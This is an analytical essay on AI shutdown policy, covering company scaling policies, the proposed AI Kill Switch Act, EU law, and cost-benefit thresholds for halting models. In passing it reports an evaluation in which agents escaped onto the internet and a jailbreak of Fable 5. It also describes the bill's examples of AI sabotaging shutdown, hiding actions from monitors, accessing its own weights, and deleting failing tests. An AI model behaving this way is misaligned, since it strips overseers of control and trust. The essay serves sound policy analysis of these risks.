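Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking ability, the US government's reason for stopping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The policy therefore gave Anthropic no rule for deciding whether to take Fable 5 offline. It does leave the company free to act in cases the policy doesn't list, and Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer.

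The EU Code is voluntary guidance on how to comply with the AI Act, and it comes closest to a withdrawal rule. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, with a safety margin. Its list of responses to unacceptable risk includes withdrawing or recalling a model. Each company still chooses its own criteria, so two signatories could treat the same danger differently. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on advanced AI.

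### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a stronger rule, promising in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote weakened this commitment by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

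Anthropic removed its commitment to pause as its models approached the thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the company published a new version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and the entry-level threshold. It kept only a more demanding threshold, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

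Anthropic had made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its security standard no longer required the safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the change therefore made little difference to the risk.

Anthropic (2026) explained the 2026 rewrite by saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. RAND had judged the highest level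 of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some merit, because halting a model prevents only the harm that the model adds. But every company can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each offer a model, and an attacker could use any one of them to cause the same $20 billion of damage. Withdrawing all five models would prevent the damage, but each company can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own would prevent none of it.

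Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, all competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. In both situations, Anthropic would lose relatively little ground to less careful rivals by delaying.

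Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is closer to the comparison in the break-even formula than a list of abilities is, but Anthropic's own executives make the judgement. Williams and Freund worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they still preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that the old rule had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

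### What OpenAI did when a model reached its limit

OpenAI kept its rule that development must halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first model to test that rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and began the partial pause described earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later. OpenAI had nearly finished preparing the release when it made the formal finding.

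OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient by then. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and separate filters were meant to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work.

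The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product. But the company itself decided when Astra had reached the threshold, which safeguards were good enough and when development could resume. It had also dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI is now revising its rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Developers would then have to justify continuing even if no test had shown the model to be dangerous.

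### Should companies fix a threshold in advance?

Holden Karnofsky argued for early commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2024. A tripwire is an AI ability that a company agrees in advance to treat as a signal for stronger safeguards, and the company pauses if those safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A company can also make the commitment before it has a finished product to sell and a rival about to release a similar one.

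Karnofsky later led the rewrite in which Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. That is awkward for the case for tripwires but doesn't refute it. Anthropic credits its old thresholds with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without excessive burden. It abandoned a promise to take much more burdensome steps on its own.

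Numerical limits have a different weakness, which is that a company can choose whichever method of combining expert estimates gives the result it wants, without falsifying anything. Suppose the limit is a 2 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and two equally credible experts estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 5 in 10,000, so the model fails. The geometric mean, another common way to combine widely differing estimates, is 1 in 10,000, so the model passes. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds reward low estimates, and they recommend using such thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them.

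A vague limit is even easier to get around, because the company doesn't have to publish an estimate. If the limit is a published number, the company can't change how much risk it accepts after seeing the result, and outsiders can check how it reached its estimate. It would help to settle the method of combining estimates at the same time. A company could also set two limits, as British nuclear regulators do, and take less drastic precautions when the estimate falls between them. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models required them, which was practical because the company didn't have to withdraw anything. If an inconclusive test automatically led to a full shutdown, companies would have a strong reason not to run the test.

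A tripwire also fails if nobody suspects that a model has the ability in question. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is low enough for a company to monitor every run, without waiting for evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

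## What must a government show before it can order a shutdown?

Few company policies say when a model must be withdrawn, so a government that wants a dangerous model shut down may have to order it. In June 2026 no US statute existed for that purpose, and officials used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed powers specifically for stopping dangerous models. Some could be used only after an incident, while others would let officials act on a danger they expect.

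The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

### Which systems the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses.

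Both thresholds leave gaps. If cloud prices halve, a model that would have cost $150 million to train now costs $75 million, and the Act may no longer cover it even though it is just as dangerous. A new company would also be exempt in the year it releases its first model, because it had no revenue the year before. For an established company's new model, coverage depends on whether the $500 million in revenue must come from that model or can come from older ones. DHS could close these gaps when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after that.

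Companies covered by the Act would have to keep the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report an incident to DHS, which is slow for a dangerous incident, since an attacker with a 2% chance of striking on any given day has about a 26% chance of striking within 15 days.

### The four kinds of incident

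DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | Must damage have happened? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage | Yes |
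| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

The Act would therefore permit some early halts. If an agent running a company's payments conceals a transfer from its monitor, DHS could halt the agent before anyone loses money. But even a well-founded estimate of danger would not be enough. Suppose engineers find a flaw that gives the payment network described earlier a 1% chance of a $100 billion failure this year. The expected harm is $1 billion, but DHS would have no power to order a halt because nothing has happened yet.

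Loss of control is the widest category. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, alters its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts its monitoring or gets access to its own weights. But the category isn't limited to those examples. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and a large developer could see that happen every day. The main protection against overreaction is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which no reasonable official would read as allowing a shutdown over a deleted test.

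The bill sets no standard of proof, and proving that an incident occurred doesn't show that harm is likely to follow. In the earlier example of a compromised model, a ten-day halt broke even at a 3.1% chance of attack. Suppose DHS is 60% sure that the model hid something from its monitor. If one such episode in ten leads to an attack, the chance of an attack is 6%, and the halt is justified. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 0.6%, which is too low to justify the halt. The bill would allow an order in both cases if DHS judged it proportionate.

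### What happens after an order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's records, as well as its weights so that the halt can be reversed. It must also warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied.

Under the bill, the company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider the order but must obey it in the meantime. DHS then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. DHS must report to Congress on the incident and the determination behind the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no test for lifting one.

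A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. But the halt in the earlier example cost $50 million a day in lost service, so a company in that position would lose less by paying the fine. DHS could also ask the attorney general to go to court, and few companies would ignore a judge. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

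### What evidence of a "credible risk" would do

The bill also describes a graduated response, which would apply "when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The steps include slowing the model, limiting users' access, disabling a capability, suspending the model, moving its work to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting it down. Severity and immediacy would determine which step to use.

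When DHS writes its rules, it must *consider* requiring companies to be technically able to take these steps, but the bill does not let DHS order a company to take them because of a credible risk. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text. The attorney general could sue over a violation that "is about to occur", but that means a violation of the Act itself, such as a company's failure to keep a working shutdown mechanism.

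The bill's phrase for these steps, "deployment corrections", appeared in a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. *Deployment Corrections* adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Its options included restricting certain users, limiting how often people could use a model or what it could do, and shutting it down entirely. The three were mainly advising developers, who could act on whatever evidence convinced them. A government that orders a company to take the same steps has to justify the order in court, which may be why the bill's drafters tied compulsory orders to an event. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also warned that most of these measures can't be enforced once a developer has published a model's weights, and the Act would have the same limitation.

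### Two incidents the Act might have missed

Behavior like that described in the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 would probably not qualify as a covered incident. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or done any known damage. The researchers got past its safeguards, and it then did what they asked. An official could still argue that it had pursued a goal Anthropic didn't intend, since Anthropic had built the safeguards against such requests. But the researchers were also testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

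If a criminal had used the same jailbreak on a real target, the testing exclusion would not apply. Lawyers could still argue over whose intentions count, because the bill refers to goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend and doesn't define "operator". If the criminal counted as an operator, the model would have been pursuing its operator's goal.

H.R. 9917 would therefore have given officials no clear authority for the June shutdown. It would not have prevented the shutdown either, because it does not limit the use of export controls, and a government that could not meet the Act's test could still use a vaguer law.

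The exclusion for testing matters even more in the Hugging Face case, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the breach behind the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. Read literally, the exclusion may cover the whole incident, because the agents were still carrying out the test when they reached Hugging Face's servers.

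DHS would have a good argument that the test legally ended when the agents left their controlled environment for the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or require to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would have a plausible defence. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the Act is aimed at systems that outsiders can use, which gives the company a second argument.

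The bill's text is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Some exclusion is sensible, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and treating every instance as an emergency would discourage testing. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would be enough.

Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

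### Other American proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list several rival bills in Congress, including H.R. 9917, S. 5417 in the Senate, and one from Rep. Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. They describe the switches in these proposals as a way to interrupt an "ongoing harmful or unwanted incident", which suggests a trigger closer to an incident already under way than to a forecast of harm. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, and the Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the result doesn't show how many senators oppose the bill.

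In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 19 November, three members of the House published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this phrase, like the "emergency" in California's proposals, relies on judgement rather than measurement. The objection is fair, but officials can't measure the probability of a new kind of harm. A law could still require them to write down their estimate and the evidence for it, which nobody did publicly in June.

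A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Officials would only have to show that a system had a forbidden trait, without estimating its danger, because Congress would already have decided that such systems were too dangerous. This would save time in an emergency, but if Congress chose a trait badly, the law would ban harmless systems too. Reason magazine (November 2026) argued, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the ban would reach AI systems people already use. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

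California is closer to acting but has no shutdown power yet. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require a kill switch. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024. The order itself did not require a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, so it set no conditions for using one.

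The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. If so, officials would have to show both that there was an emergency and that the company would not contain the system. Developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

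### European law

EU law already lets authorities act against an AI system before an incident occurs. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. A risk here means the potential to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

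Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The European Commission can request safety measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article sets no separate evidence test for this more drastic step, only a general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

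The Commission could therefore act on evidence that would not be enough for DHS under H.R. 9917. An independent evaluation showing that a jailbreak gave novices serious hacking abilities might justify a request, even if no criminal had used the jailbreak. But an evaluation takes time, and the Commission may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. This process is reasonable for a danger that will grow over months but poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already copying itself.

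### How older US laws define an imminent hazard

For decades, American regulators have stopped dangerous activities before anyone is hurt. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area. A danger is imminent if it "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before someone can fix it. A roof that is likely to fall tonight qualifies if propping it up will take until tomorrow.

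The federal pesticide law has a similar test with a longer timescale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend a pesticide if its use during cancellation proceedings would be likely to cause unreasonable harm. In August 2024 the EPA used the emergency version of this power for the first time in almost 40 years, to stop sales and use of the weedkiller DCPA. The agency acted on studies indicating that exposure during pregnancy could alter thyroid hormones in the fetus and impair brain development, and it did not have to identify a child whom DCPA had injured.

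Both laws require comparing the time until the harm with the time needed to deal with it. The same comparison should decide whether to halt an AI system during an investigation. Suppose a real attacker has a 0.1% chance of striking on any given day. The chance of a strike is about 0.5% during a five-day investigation and about 52% during a two-year legal proceeding. The same threat can therefore justify an emergency halt under a slow procedure but not under a fast one. A government that can investigate AI incidents quickly will need fewer emergency orders.

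The hazardous waste law requires less. The EPA can act if waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, and courts have accepted that a risk of harm is enough. Fable 5 might well have met a test with that wording. On the public evidence, it would probably have failed the mine inspector's test, because nobody had shown that serious harm was to be expected before Anthropic could repair its filters.

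| Law or proposal | What officials must show | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| S. 5417 and Kean's bill | Probably an ongoing incident | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The system is superintelligent or has a forbidden trait | Introduced, not law |
| Newsom's order of 18 September | Nothing, as it created no shutdown power | Led to the recommendations below |
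| California's recommendations | An emergency, and a company that refuses to act | Awaiting legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Law |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Serious, substantiated concern for safety measures; necessity for withdrawal | Law |
| US mine safety law | Death or serious harm reasonably expected before a repair | Law |
| US pesticide law | Unreasonable harm likely during the proceedings | Law |
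| US hazardous waste law | Waste may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | Law |

The older laws suggest that H.R. 9917 could have allowed orders based on credible risk without inventing a new legal idea. But evidence of risk is harder to get for AI. A mine inspector has seen many bad roofs and knows roughly how often they fall, and the EPA can require laboratory studies. Officials looking at a new AI model have much less to compare it with, so "reasonably expected" would be a less definite standard for AI than for mines.

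### The case against a shutdown power

Some governments don't want this authority, and the UK government refused to adopt it in September 2026. The main American objection is that officials will abuse a broad power. The June order supports this concern because it applied to a company already in a dispute with the government. Without published evidence, outsiders had no good way to rule out that the order was a punishment.

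A narrow trigger is one protection against misuse, but the trigger in H.R. 9917 is broader than it first appears. If nearly every large developer has had incidents that fit the bill's definition of loss of control, an official who wants to hurt a particular company can probably find one. Proportionality and court review would help, but an order takes effect at once, and a few weeks offline could do lasting damage to a company that later wins its case. Nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. There are good security reasons for this, but the public would have to rely on Congress and the courts to check the evidence.

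Refusing to create a shutdown power doesn't remove the danger of abuse, as the export controls showed. A statute that required a specific finding, a published summary of the evidence and an expiry date for the order would constrain officials more than the law they used in June. These requirements only work if Congress also stops officials from using the older law when the new one is inconvenient, and H.R. 9917 doesn't do that.

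### Blocking a model before anyone trains it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would let the government block risky training, a power that would apply earlier than any of these emergency orders. Frontier developers would also have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

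Officials who block a training run can't point to an incident, because the model doesn't exist yet. They have to rely on earlier models, the developer's plans and forecasts of what more training will produce. This evidence is weak, but the halt may also be cheap, because no customers depend on the model yet. If a month's delay costs $100 million and would avert 80% of a $20 billion loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is about 0.6%. The cost rises if the government keeps blocking the run, or if a foreign competitor trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Under the proposed 60-to-90-day wait, officials would have to prove only that a model was much stronger than the last one, not that it was dangerous.

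According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. But a power to block the riskiest training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks had defended the June order, which stopped two of Anthropic's models without any of the outside testing that Amodei wants to require.

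## Why do people with different exposures want different thresholds?

In June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the facts, but they also had different things to lose. An organisation's exposure is what it stands to lose from the harm and from the halt. Each party can put its own figures for these losses into the break-even formula and get its own threshold.

### Three parties and one risk

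Suppose a flaw in an AI model may let attackers into computer networks, including those of organisations that have never used the model. Everyone agrees that the chance of an attack is 4% and that shutting down the model would prevent 80% of each party's loss.

| Party | Cost of the halt | Loss from an attack | Break-even probability | Average loss a halt averts at 4% | Choice at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
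| Developer | $500 million | $2 billion | 31% | $64 million | Carry on |
| Hospital that relies on the model | $5 million | $10 million | 63% | $320,000 | Carry on |
| Electricity utility that doesn't use it | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% | $3.2 million | Halt |

None of the three is reasoning badly. The developer would pay $500 million to avoid an average loss of $64 million, while the utility would spend perhaps a few days checking its own systems to avoid an average loss 32 times as large as the cost of those checks.

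The hospital would want a higher threshold for a shutdown than the developer, although it has far less money at stake, because a halt would cost it half as much as the attack would. Regulators may therefore face resistance from AI companies' customers as well as from the companies themselves.

### Is the argument about the stakes or the odds?

A second utility might face the same costs and losses but put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. It would keep the system running. The two utilities disagree only about the probability, so a good investigation could settle their disagreement.

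An investigation would probably not settle the argument between the first utility and the hospital. They want different things at every probability of an attack between 0.1% and 63%, so better evidence would bring them to agree only if it put the probability outside that range. Otherwise, someone would have to change what one of them stands to lose.

Asking each side what it would do at an agreed probability helps tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, but public arguments about AI often skip this step. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of a loose bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or an AI hacker bringing down the economy was too great, according to Common Dreams. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from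 present models low. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice Lawrence's limit, and for a worse outcome, yet he works for a company that builds AI. He may believe that his work lowers the risk, or that one company's halt would achieve little, so the two men might still disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the odds.

Disagreements about the threshold also get mixed up with disagreements about the risk, because people with a lot to lose from a halt have a motive to believe that the risk is small. The developer could honestly defend its position by saying that its threshold is 31%, but it will find it easier to say publicly that the risk is below 1%. Outside evaluators can correct a biased risk estimate, but the developer's threshold will still be high.

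### Compensation, liability and insurance

The developer in the example could pay the utility to accept the risk. At a 4% risk, carrying on costs the utility $3.1 million more, on average, than halting. The developer saves $436 million by carrying on, so it could cover that difference more than a hundred times over.

A payment in advance covers only the average loss, and the utility would still face a 4% chance of losing $100 million. Liability would instead make the developer pay for the damage if it happens. A utility that expects full payment no longer needs a halt, and the developer has to count the utility's loss as its own. Liability to one utility lowers the developer's threshold only from 31% to 30%, but with 200 such utilities the developer would face losses of $22 billion and its threshold would fall to 2.8%. At a 4% risk, it would then halt the system without being ordered to,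 and no official would have to work out what everyone stood to lose.

Liability makes a developer cautious only if it can pay for the damage. A smaller company may have little reason to halt, because the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose the developer is worth $5 billion. An attack would bankrupt it, but even after a halt, the remaining fifth of the damage would cost it $4.4 billion. Halting would therefore save the owners only $600 million in the event of an attack. Since the halt itself would cost $500 million, their break-even probability would be 83%.

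Compulsory insurance could restore the developer's reason to halt. If the law required the developer to insure the utilities' $20 billion, an insurer who accepted the 4% risk would charge at least $800 million if the model kept running and $160 million if it was halted. The developer would then save $640 million in premiums by spending $500 million on the halt. This works only if the premium changes with the evidence. A policy priced a year ago gives the developer no reason to halt today, and may make it more careless. An insurer could instead make cover conditional, for example by ending it if the developer keeps a model running after a specified alert.

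US nuclear law uses some of these tools. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but it also caps their total liability. Similar rules for AI would require proving which model an attacker used, which is difficult. Liability and insurance also can't compensate the people a disaster kills.

### Competition and dependence

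A developer that halts alone may lose customers for good. If $300 million of business moves to a rival, the developer's cost rises from $500 million to $800 million and its threshold from 31% to 50%. Most of that $300 million isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains it. The developer still has to count it, so competition makes a company more reluctant to halt than the public interest justifies. A rule that stopped every model with the same flaw would remove this part of the cost. Lawrence told voters that OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down while they had to compete for market share, and that only the federal government could intervene.

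Customers become more reluctant to halt an AI system as they grow more dependent on it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advised organisations to plan for one. Planning can also lower the threshold. If a backup system cut the hospital's cost from $5 million to $300,000, its break-even probability would fall from 63% to just under 4%, and it would want a halt, as the utility does. A government that wants the option of halting early might therefore do well to require backups in hospitals and banks, even though they cost money in years when nobody needs them. Without backups, thresholds will tend to rise as people stop practising how to work without the system.

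### Why a regulator fears one mistake more than the other

Officials don't personally bear most of the losses from shutting down a system or leaving it running, but they do get blamed. Research on drug approval is the best guide to how this affects their decisions. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, journalists can find the victims. If it delays a good one, the patients who die waiting usually don't know that the drug could have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than the patients would.

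In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), the economist Andrew Lo, with Leah Isakov and Vahid Montazerhodjat, tested whether the FDA's standard was too strict. A standard trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. They compared the harm from approving drugs that don't work with the harm from rejecting drugs that do, and concluded that the best chance to allow was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was thus far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, because it applied one threshold to patients with very different exposures.

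In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when a disease had wealthy patient groups and more press coverage. Regulators evidently respond to the harm caused by delay when somebody draws attention to it.

Adding blame to the formula changes an official's threshold. The three parties in the example have a combined break-even probability of 30%. If an official expects ten times as much blame for a dollar of damage from an attack as for a dollar lost to a needless halt, the official's threshold is 3%. At a 4% risk, the official will order the halt even though, on average, it costs the parties far more than it saves them.

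AI regulators may not always lean this way. Patients rarely miss a drug that never reached the market, but users of a popular model notice within minutes when it goes offline. After the June shutdown, a customer sued and security specialists signed an open letter. An official might therefore find it easier to block an unreleased model than to withdraw a popular one, even if the two are equally dangerous.

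### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

For the most powerful AI, the cost of halting includes everything that the technology might have done for people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, people should continue until

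v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) starts at roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and their lives are worth more in dollars, so v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

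How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At an annual risk of 2%, the right-hand side drops to 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start. Jones wrote that the 1% and 2% figures were "completely made up". They illustrate how the answer changes with the risk and are not forecasts.

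In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth, and only up to 7.1% for infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much happiness money can buy. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, they should accept up to 29% for the same 10% growth, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does.

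Jones acknowledged that the second version leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, reported that a pause was best in some cases. Jones also assumed that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. As he noted, many people would consider extinction worse, and they would accept less risk than the model implies.

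### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached far higher figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something, and about 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. For a chance of failure x, launching it immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

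(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is as high as 97% mainly because Bostrom assumes 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. In this model, Bostrom also values a year in the distant future as much as next year. With the 3% annual discount he uses later in the paper, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. He also counts only people who are already alive, so the loss of all future generations has no weight.

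A launch can also be delayed, and most of the paper is about when to launch. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, a person with 40 years left to live should wait about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, the same person should launch immediately, because waiting would gain so little.

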